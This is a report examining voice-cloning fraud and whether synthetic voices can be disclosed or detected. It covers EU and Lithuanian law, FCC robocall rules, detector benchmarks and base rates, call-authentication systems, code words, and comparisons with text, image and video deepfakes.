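A second proposal of hers, which Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian MPs seek consent for realistic voice and image imitations* (2026) reported on 5 December, comes closer to covering private communication. A group of MPs wants to amend copyright law so that nobody may publish a realistic imitation of a person's voice or appearance, or pass it to someone else, without the explicit consent of the person imitated. The rule would apply to non-commercial use, parody and satire, and would last for 50 years after the person's death.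 Sending a relative a prank voicemail in someone else's cloned voice, which European disclosure rules do not cover, could count as passing on an imitation and so might become illegal in Lithuania. It is less clear whether speaking through a voice converter on a live call would count.

Martinkutė and Perminas report in *Siekdama apsaugoti nuo klastočių, Seimo narių grupė siūlo įtvirtinti teisę į balsą* that another group of members proposed adding a right to one's voice to the Civil Code to protect people against unlawful cloning. The press reports mention no duty in any of the three proposals to tell listeners that a voice is synthetic. Any protection that Article 50 of the AI Act gives listeners already applies in Lithuania, because the Act applies directly in every member state.

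### Why have a duty that criminals ignore?

A requirement to label synthetic voices will not deter a man who is willing to extort $5,400 from a mother. Defenders of disclosure law argue that it still helps against fraud because it also binds the people whose products and networks he uses, and because it gives the authorities something to charge him with.

The case for disclosure laws is strongest for toolmakers. They are identifiable companies with customers and assets to lose, and providers outside the EU are covered if they sell there. An AI agent that announces itself can warn a victim who has no detector and suspects nothing. For voice conversion and recorded clones, the company only has to mark the audio, which helps the victim only if the mark survives the call and something on their phone can read it. Criminals can also avoid regulated tools by running open models on their own computers.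 That takes more effort and skill than signing up for a cloning service, so the duty may deter careless criminals, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Disclosure laws place few duties on carriers. The AI Act leaves them out, and American carriers have duties under separate rules on illegal robocalls. Every voice provider must describe its precautions against robocalls in a federal database, according to the FCC (2026). The agency can remove a company from the database, which shuts it out of American phone networks (FCC, July 2026 announcement). *FCC strengthens Robocall Mitigation Database* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) describes a January rule that strengthens this system. Such measures can work against a company that transmits millions of illegal calls, but they do much less against one person who dials a number by hand, since that call looks like any other.

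Disclosure laws add little to the charges that prosecutors can already bring against a fraudulent caller. Fraud is already a crime, and in the United States wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can convict a caller of fraud without showing how he produced the voice. To punish him for an unlabelled clone, the authorities would have to prove that the voice was cloned, and few reported cases include a recording that could settle this. In the EU, market surveillance authorities impose the fines for breaches of Article 50. They are mostly product regulators, and they are poorly placed to find an anonymous caller in another country.

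A separate offence could still help when the deception is clear but fraud is hard to prove. The FCC fined Kramer, for example, but he was not convicted of a crime. A duty to label would suit such cases better, because authorities would not have to prove that Kramer intended to deceive, only that he used a clone that could mislead people and did not announce it. This would help much more with public robocalls, where thousands of people receive the same recording, than with a call to one mother.

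Some legal duties are useful even though criminals break them, because the breach is visible. Police notice a car without number plates because every legal car has them. Human callers don't carry a label, so a fraudster who uses a cloned voice without one sounds like any other caller.

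## Checking a caller when there is no mark

A criminal using a cloned voice will not disclose it, and the audio may carry no readable mark. Software can still test whether the audio is synthetic. Confirming the caller's identity is a separate task, and some of the best ways to do it do not rely on the voice.

### Software that judges the sound

To build a detector that needs no watermark, developers train a neural network on labeled recordings of real and synthetic speech so that it scores the synthetic ones higher. According to *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026), most developers start from a large model that has already learned the general structure of speech and add a small network that turns its output into a score.

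No one specifies which features of the sound the network should use, so it may learn to rely on traces that a vocoder leaves or on quirks of the training recordings that have nothing to do with synthesis. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) cut the silences out of all their recordings in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, partly to stop detectors from relying on such quirks.

A detector's operator must choose a threshold above which a voice counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people. Researchers usually avoid the choice by reporting the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of clones missed equals the share of real voices flagged. Sun and colleagues write that early public benchmarks made the EER standard and also encouraged "benchmark overfitting", in which a detector learns the peculiarities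 of one data set.

*Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard, makes that harder by pooling the scores from 14 test sets and applying one threshold to all of them. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports a pooled EER of 1.45% for its commercial system. Xiao and Dang's best model, which anyone can download, reaches 2.14%, while the next best downloadable model on the leaderboard reaches 9.52%.

Detectors in use run at a fixed threshold, and Podonos, which runs another leaderboard, tests them that way. It uses 4,524 English clips, half of them made by about 25 speech generators, and keeps the answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, analyse the October results, in which their own company came first with three errors. The best error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October. But the commercial detectors wrongly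 flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of real voices, and nine of the 11 downloadable detectors did little better than chance. With results this varied, a buyer learns very little from the claim that a product "detects deepfakes".

### New generators, other languages and phone lines

The real voices in the Podonos test were people reading English aloud in recordings from three public collections. Calls vary much more. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), King, a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, considers speech from a new kind of generator a fundamental problem for detectors and says every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

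In *RVCBench* (2026), the same detector had an EER of 0% on clips from one cloning system and 57% on clips from another. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing, because the detector tends to rate clones as more human than real speakers. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector with an EER of 0.83% on familiar generators did worse on eight newer ones. Fraudsters can choose the generator and test their clips on a downloadable detector until one passes.

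In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on real and fake clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, collected from seven social media platforms. A detector trained on a standard laboratory set had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.15% on that set, 7.25% on English clips from YouTube and 49.4% on the new collection. Better training data lowered the last figure only to 27.65%. Language cannot fully explain the errors, since three other detectors had EERs of 34% to 46% on the new collection's English clips alone. Newer generators and the platforms' compression probably account for much of the rest.

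*SpeechFake* (2025) tests the effect of language alone by using the same generators in training and testing. Detection error rose on languages missing from the training data, notably French and Hindi, but most of that increase disappeared with a detector built on a model pretrained on speech in many languages.

Xiao and Dang found that a detector can separate real from synthetic speech well in each language and still flag most of the genuine recordings in one of them. They trained the same model on two collections of speech, one more than ten times the size of the other. The version with more training data had an EER of at most 1.95% in each of seven languages. With a single threshold for all of them, however, it flagged 92.9% of the genuine Russian audiobook recordings and 32.2% of the Spanish ones as fake. Its scores for real Russian speech were higher overall. The version with less training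 data flagged at most 3.1% of the genuine recordings in any language. Xiao and Dang advise setting the threshold on genuine speech of the kind the detector will be used on. A phone company could do this for each language, but not for every microphone and location.

Detectors often rely on signs of a fake voice above 8 kHz, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), and phone codecs discard that part of the sound. *SENTRY* (2026) reports that its real-time detector had an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% through a simulated landline, although the two tests used different recordings.

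A simple detector lost far more accuracy when the codec changed. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) tested one that used 36 measurements of each clip, and its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. A version with only four measurements, all of the voice's lowest resonance, went from 17.0% to 22.9%. The extra measurements reduced errors on clean audio but not on compressed audio.

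Clean-up software causes the opposite error. In *AUDDT* (2025), a standard detector flagged 82% of genuine recordings as fake after a neural network had enhanced them. Calling apps use similar software to remove background noise, so a detector could flag a real daughter's call as fake because her phone had cleaned up her voice.

In the most realistic phone test, from Microsoft, Delgado and colleagues had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using ten text-to-speech tools and at least 16 types of phone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine callers, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of the clones that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker. Training on clips that had passed through real phone calls helped more than using a much larger model. The test had only 2,263 call segments and no live voice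 conversion, and its ten tools are a small sample of what a criminal can download.

Podonos has released versions of its clips processed with landline, mobile and internet call codecs. Nobody has published scores on them yet, but results for mobile codecs may follow soon.

Bontcheva and colleagues call this kind of software "forensic detection" and wrote in June 2026 that it was not "mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. That judgment already looks dated for clean English clips but still seems right for phone calls. Companies that sign the European code may add the software as an extra, to catch content whose mark someone has stripped out. They may also restrict the results to verified experts such as police and fact-checkers, which would exclude a mother trying to check a caller.

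### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of clones and flags 0.1% of real voices, as the Podonos winner did on clean audio. In a million calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 clones and wrongly flag about 1,000 real voices.

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
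- Share of alarms that are right: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

Someone who answers five calls a day would get a false alarm about every 200 days and a call from a cloned voice about every five and a half years. She would probably have stopped paying attention to the alarms by the time a cloned voice called.

The detector is far more informative than human listeners. Its alarm multiplies the odds that a voice is cloned by 0.9/0.001, or 900. When Lavan's listeners judged a voice to be artificial, the odds rose by a factor of only 0.42/0.38, or about 1.1. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so even after the detector's alarm they are only about 1 to 11.

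The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct changes with how common clones are, for this detector and for Microsoft's on clones fed directly into the phone.

| Calls that use a clone | 90% caught, 0.1% false positives | 88.2% caught, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% |

Nobody knows what share of calls are clones, but it must be much higher among calls that ask for money. Suppose that one genuine call in a thousand asks for money, and that every fraudulent clone does. Of the million calls, about 1,100 ask for money, and 100 of those are clones. If the detector checks only these 1,100, it flags 90 clones and one real caller, so 99% of its alarms are right. Even with the error rates from Microsoft's phone test, about 90% would be right.

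However, the check can start only if software or the person on the phone notices the request for money. Software would have to listen to the words of private calls, and a mother who believes her daughter is in danger has no reason to press a button to run the check.

The lack of an alarm can also mislead her. The detector misses 10 of the 100 clones, so about 1% of the unflagged money calls are still clones, compared with 9% of all money calls. A "no AI detected" message during those 10 calls would help the fraudster. A correct alarm does not prove fraud either, since some people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease talk through a clone of their own voice.

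### What the caller's number proves

American phone companies already authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a digitally signed statement about the number, and the company at the other end checks the signature. At the highest of the statement's three levels, A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At B it vouches only that it knows the customer, and at C only for where the call entered its network.

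INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two associations of American carriers, told the regulator that call signatures are meant to show which company a call came from and whether the caller has the right to use the number. The signature does not verify the voice, so a fraudster who calls from his own phone in a cloned voice can have a valid one.

STIR/SHAKEN call signing helps against faked numbers, like the one that put a daughter's name on the screen in Boone County. But a call loses its signature if any part of its route runs over older, non-internet equipment, as the FCC (2025) acknowledged when it proposed to close that loophole. T-Mobile also reported faked calls with level A signatures, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

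Phone companies bear the cost, and the person who answers doesn't have to do anything, which helps if she is frightened. The FCC notes that the signatures also help companies trace calls and decide which to block. In *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), the agency proposed giving people better information about who is calling. Better information will not always be enough. Deborah Del Mastro, for example, answered a call from a number she did not know and stayed on the line for five hours.

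### Calling back and code words

Calling a relative on a number you already have lets you check a caller's story without relying on the voice, the displayed number or a detector. If a daughter who is supposedly in trouble answers and is safe, the story is false, whether the crying voice came from a clone, an actor or a stranger. This works even if the caller faked her number, because faking a number changes the number shown on an incoming call but does not redirect calls made to the real one.

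If the relative doesn't answer, that proves nothing, since people at work often don't pick up. Phoning her also requires hanging up, or finding a second phone, while someone threatens to hurt a child. Scammers plan for this. Arshad reports that the man who called Del Mastro asked whether anyone was with her. When she finally phoned her daughter, the deception ended at once. Her case suggests that the check works but that it is hard to get people to make it.

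Fraudsters also use secrecy to keep businesses from checking a caller, as in the ransom calls made in the name of Italy's defence minister. A company can require a call-back on every large payment so that employees don't have to decide whether to check, though this delays genuine payments.

Kimberly Hyun, the marketing professor Arshad interviewed, recommends agreeing on a code word that only the two relatives know. A caller who gives the right word almost certainly knows the secret, however the voice sounds. The relatives only have to agree on the word in advance and remember to use it.

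A wrong code word is weaker evidence of fraud than the right one is of a genuine caller, because real relatives forget. If one in ten genuine callers forgot the word and no fraudster knew it, a wrong answer would multiply the odds of fraud by ten. That justifies calling back, but not ignoring a child who may be in trouble. Fraudsters can also phone the daughter first, in a clone of her mother's voice, and ask for the word.

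No study seems to have tested whether people remember to ask for a code word during a distress call. A frightened parent would have to think of it herself, and the caller may put the "daughter" on for only a few seconds before taking the phone back.

### Voices as passwords

Some banks have let customers identify themselves on the phone by voice. Software turns the caller's speech into an embedding and compares it with one stored when the customer signed up. Cloning software tries to reproduce the voice that an embedding describes, so a good clone should pass this test. King writes that such systems can be highly vulnerable to synthetic speech and must include a countermeasure, which in practice means a deepfake detector.

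Banks can tolerate false alarms better than families can. At Microsoft's 1% false-alarm rate, a call centre with 10,000 genuine calls a day would flag about 100 customers and ask each an extra security question. Missed clones are the bigger problem, since 12% to 24% got through in the Microsoft test.

Banks are therefore reconsidering voice as proof of identity. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes how hard it is to establish trust when AI can also imitate a customer's face and behaviour, so replacing a voice check with a video call is not an obvious improvement. Italian banks have had to explain their countermeasures against cloned voices, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026). There seems to be no public count of banks that have dropped voice recognition altogether.

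Approval in a banking app is the usual alternative. It takes the customer a few seconds and shows that someone has the customer's phone and can unlock it. But it protects only against someone posing as the customer. Del Mastro sent the $5,400 herself, so she would have passed any test of her identity.

### Warnings during the call

Phones can also look for signs of a scam in what the caller says. By 2025, Google offered Scam Detection on its Pixel phones in the United States. Software on the phone analyses the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as pressure to move money urgently, and warns the user with a sound, a vibration and a message on the screen. It cannot show whether a voice is cloned, but it can catch human impostors as well as clones. It also has a less severe base-rate problem than a clone detector, because scam calls as a whole are more common than those that use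 cloned voices.

The feature takes away some privacy even though the analysis stays on the phone, so Google left it off by default. Google also did not run it on calls from a user's contacts. That avoids false alarms when a real daughter asks for money, but a caller who fakes the daughter's number, as in Boone County, might never trigger a check.

Simpler tools block or label numbers that have already drawn complaints. The FCC published guides to these tools for iPhone and Android users in September 2026 (Smith, *FCC Rolls Out New Tools to Help Americans Block Robocalls*, 2026). The tools do little against a fraudster who uses a new number for each family. At a panel in July, speakers warned that anti-fraud tools cannot keep up with scammers who use AI and cheap internet calling (Broadband Breakfast, *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls*, 2026).

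Unlike a code word or a call-back, a warning does not require the victim to think of it. Whether victims would act on one is unknown. Customers hung up on sales chatbots that identified themselves, but they had nothing to lose, whereas a mother on the phone with a supposed kidnapper believes that hanging up would risk her daughter's life. A useful warning would therefore have to tell her what to do next, such as texting her daughter from the same phone without ending the call.

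## Is a voice harder to disclose than an image, a video or a text?

Calling a relative back exposes a fake text message or video call as well as a fake phone call. Voice shares much of its difficulty with other media, so the claim that it is the hardest case needs a comparison. The comparison here uses the five questions from the start, which cover unaided detection, labels, marks, duty and harm.

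### What people notice unaided

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), for years the best comparison, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They were right 62% of the time on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text. The audio figure rests on only eight results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 83%. All four intervals include 50%, the score for guessing.

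*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Average detection accuracy was below 50% for images and never above 60% for audio or text.

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports how well people distinguished real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. In an experiment with 1,006 people, in which the fakes used text-to-speech audio, accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. The transcript readers had to judge whether the president would have said those words, which is a different task from spotting machine-written text.

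In another experiment, closer to ordinary life, the researchers asked 200 people what came to mind rather than whether the speeches were genuine. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio the figures were 13% and 9%, and for transcripts 7% and 5%. People who are not looking for a fake therefore rarely notice one in audio, and even less often in a transcript.

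Newer studies disagree about how hard synthetic voice is to detect compared with other media. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in 2025, showed 1,276 people content in a mock news feed. Their accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Across all media, participants judged 64.6% of the real items and 61.2% of those with synthetic content to be authentic. This gives a d′ of about 0.09, as low as that of Lavan's listeners for voice clones.

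Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people recognise AI voices more easily than images, and images more easily than text. All three voice results were reliably above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. But one of the three voice results comes from Lavan's work and almost certainly describes the generic voices rather than the clones. Lavan's listeners were right about the clones only about 52% of the time, which is not reliably above chance for a group of 50.

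The most direct test of clones, however, found voices harder to judge than faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked the same 172 young adults to tell real faces and voices from synthetic ones. The voices were Lavan's recordings and clones, and the synthetic faces came from Adobe's Firefly image generator. Participants judged 65.5% of the faces correctly (d′ = 0.85) and 54% of the voices (d′ = 0.20). They were about equally confident on both tasks. They tended to be surer when they were right about a face, but their confidence about voices predicted correct answers slightly worse than chance.

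| Comparison | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diel and colleagues, 56 papers | 52% | 53% | 62% | 57% |
| Groh and colleagues, political speeches | 58% | – | 65% | 74% with sound |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, news feed | – | 49.4% | 53.7% | 54.5% with sound |
| Ivory and colleagues, faces and voice clones | – | 65.5% | 54% | – |

People detect synthetic audio in general at least as well as synthetic images or text, and slightly better in most comparisons. Good voice clones are harder to detect than generic synthetic voices, and they were harder to detect than synthetic faces in the one experiment that tested the same people on both. Nobody seems to have tested the same people on current clones and current AI-written text, but accuracy on both is close to guessing.

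The choice of software affects these scores as much as the medium does. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that viewers caught 72% of deepfake videos. For photographs, *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites earlier results ranging from 48% to 76%. Using different generators could easily reverse the ranking of the media.

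Seeing the speaker helps people catch a false voice. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed recorded clips of people talking to 80 participants with different levels of hearing. The 31 hearing participants caught 90% of the clips with only a fake voice, 86% of those with only a fake picture, and 87% of those with both. Many participants judged by whether the sound matched the lips, which someone on the phone cannot do. The 17 deaf participants who did not use cochlear implants caught only 41% of the voice-only fakes, so which medium is hardest to judge also depends on the person's hearing.

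### Why short texts carry no mark

Text has the weakest marks. Under the European code, audio, images and video carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Text inside a PDF or a Word document does too, because the file has room for metadata. Free-form text, such as words on a website or in a chat, has no file around it. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore accept a watermark alone, and they require none on texts shorter than 200 tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of words that language models work with, and 200 of them make roughly 150 English words.)

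The limit follows from how text watermarks usually work. A sound wave can be changed slightly without altering the words, but a text has only its words to change, so the software nudges the model's choice among suitable ones. In a simple design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model favours one half. Suppose marked text takes 65% of its tokens from the favoured half, while ordinary text takes 50% on average. In ordinary text of *n* tokens, the share from the favoured half has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n* across texts.

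- At 200 tokens, 65% is 4.2 standard deviations above average, and ordinary text would reach it by chance about once in 90,000 texts.
- At 30 tokens, 65% is only 1.6 standard deviations above average, and ordinary text would reach it about once in 20 texts.

A message such as "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, this is my new number, can you send me some money today?" has about 20 tokens, so a text watermark would be very hard to detect in it. The same message spoken in a cloned voice lasts seven or eight seconds, about the length of the clips often used to test audio watermarks.

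Longer texts have problems too, because a person can paraphrase them or translate them into another language and back, which changes many of the words that carry the mark. Under the code, companies should test their marks against both. Because detection is less reliable for text than for other media, companies may for now restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts such as police, journalists and researchers. A mother who receives a suspicious written message therefore has no right to run the check herself. If the fraudster sent a voice message instead, she could use the provider's detector, provided that the voice tool marked its output and she knew which detector to use.

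Images and recorded videos are files, so platforms can check them for both kinds of mark. A live video call lacks this advantage, but it can carry a watermark in its picture as well as its sound, while a phone call has only sound.

### A screen and an ear

Voice's biggest disadvantage is in labelling. The European code calls for an on-screen icon with the letters "AI" that people notice at once, without clicking. The icon can stay in the corner of a photograph or a video call as long as the picture is visible, while a spoken label on a phone call is over in seconds. The icon can also have a second layer that explains what the AI changed.

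Synthetic text is harder to disclose than it looks. A website can put a notice above an article, but a reader can copy a paragraph without the notice. A chat app could keep a notice at the top of the screen, but only if its operator knew that software was writing the messages.

Warning people that they might be talking to a chatbot can make them much better at telling whether they are. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, people warned beforehand identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't. The experiment had only 21 participants, all women, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it suggests that people can find signs of a chatbot in conversation when they have a reason to look. Warnings have helped listeners much less in judging voices.

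### The rivals at their best

Text is arguably the hardest to disclose. Short messages carry no mark, readers perform near chance at telling AI text from human writing, and European law requires a label only on certain published texts. A chatbot can also write to thousands of people at once. The FBI attributes far more AI-related losses to investment fraud, which includes chatbot conversations along with fake videos and voices, than to distress calls.

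However, a label saying that AI wrote a message would often be of little use to the victim. People have never been able to verify a sender from typed words alone, and a fraudster can type the messages himself. A mother who gets a text from an unknown number needs to know whether her daughter sent it, and an "AI-generated" label would not show that, because her daughter may use AI to write her messages too. The same label on a call would be a strong warning, because few daughters would phone home in a clone of their own voice.

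Images arguably reach the most people. A person scrolling through a feed can take in a picture at a glance and share a screenshot of it, and each copy can lose the metadata and label. Groh and colleagues mention the fake images of Donald Trump's arrest that appeared on social media in March 2023, before his indictment. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants were least accurate on pictures of human faces, at 46.6%. But wide circulation also exposes an image to people who can check it. A platform can label it after the first complaint, journalists can trace it, and the person pictured can deny it publicly.

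Sexual images are the most serious objection to ranking voice first on harm. A fake nude humiliates the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a perfect label would prevent little of the damage. That is a reason to prohibit and remove such images, as American law now does, but it does not make them hard to disclose. In voice fraud, by contrast, the victim loses money only because she believes the caller, so a disclosure that reached her in time would prevent most of the harm.

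Of the three, live video has the strongest claim to being harder to disclose than a voice, since a fake video call includes a cloned voice and adds a face. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), an attacker needs only one public photo and a consumer graphics card to swap faces in real time, and can feed the result into the call as if it came from a camera. The face can also make the voice more believable. Groh and colleagues played people an actor imitating the two presidents. Listeners recognised the imitation about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75% when it accompanied real footage of the president. Similarly, the worker at Arup's Hong Kong office was suspicious at first, but was reassured by seeing what looked like colleagues he knew.

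But a victim can also test a face in more ways than a voice. On a video call, they can ask the caller to turn their head, change expression or cover part of the face, which can expose errors in the swap. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested such requests in 108 live sessions and found that some gestures help little or not at all. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that live face swaps were still of lower quality than those made offline, and looked best when the attacker resembled the target. On a phone call, the nearest equivalent is an unexpected question, which is a weak test of live voice conversion.

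### Sound or live conversation?

Unlike a photograph on a news site, a phone call is sound, and it is also a private, live conversation. Three cases help to separate these two differences.

Listeners to a podcast in a cloned voice hear the voice but don't converse with it. When a newspaper publishes such a podcast in its regular host's voice, disclosure mostly works because the newspaper announces the clone. Listeners then don't have to detect the synthetic voice by ear, which they may be unable to do.

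That comparison favours the podcast because its publisher is honest and the phone fraudster is not. Suppose instead that a criminal publishes a podcast in a celebrity's cloned voice to promote a fake investment. He will not label it, but the recording stays available, so the platform can check it for marks, the celebrity can disown it, and a doubtful listener can play it to a friend before sending money. Listeners are less likely to learn that the voice is cloned than with the newspaper's podcast, but they still have several chances to find out after publication.

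A fraudulent text chat is almost as hard to disclose as a fraudulent voice call, even though it has no sound. When a criminal poses as a daughter from a new number, the mother has almost nothing to detect. The messages carry no label and are too short for a watermark, and the exchange looks ordinary to the messaging service. If the criminal uses an AI agent, he can pick one that doesn't give the notice European law requires.

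A live fake video call has both, plus a picture, and disclosure fails there for the same reasons as on a phone call. The screen makes disclosure slightly easier, since meeting software could display a warning if it had a reliable detector.

The table assumes a criminal in every column.

| Question | Podcast | Text chat | Video call | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim tell unaided? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, with tests | Rarely |
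| Is there room for a label? | Spoken and on screen | On screen | On screen | Spoken only |
| Can a mark arrive? | Yes, in the file | Not in short messages | Only a watermark | Only a watermark |
| Who might disclose it? | Toolmaker, platform | Maker of an AI agent | Toolmaker | Toolmaker |
| How long to decide? | Days | Minutes to days | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |

Most of the difficulty arises because the conversation is private and live. Platforms, journalists and other listeners aren't there to add a label later, and the victim has no time to look for one herself. A voicemail is also private, but the recipient has time to check it. A livestream also happens in real time, but it is public, so the platform can put a warning on the screen while it is still running.

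A voice can still convince a mother when a text would not. She has a reason to ask for proof if she gets a text from an unknown number, but if she hears her daughter crying, she believes she already has it. She can also show a written chat to a relative or a bank clerk and delay her reply while she checks, whereas a caller can forbid her to hang up.
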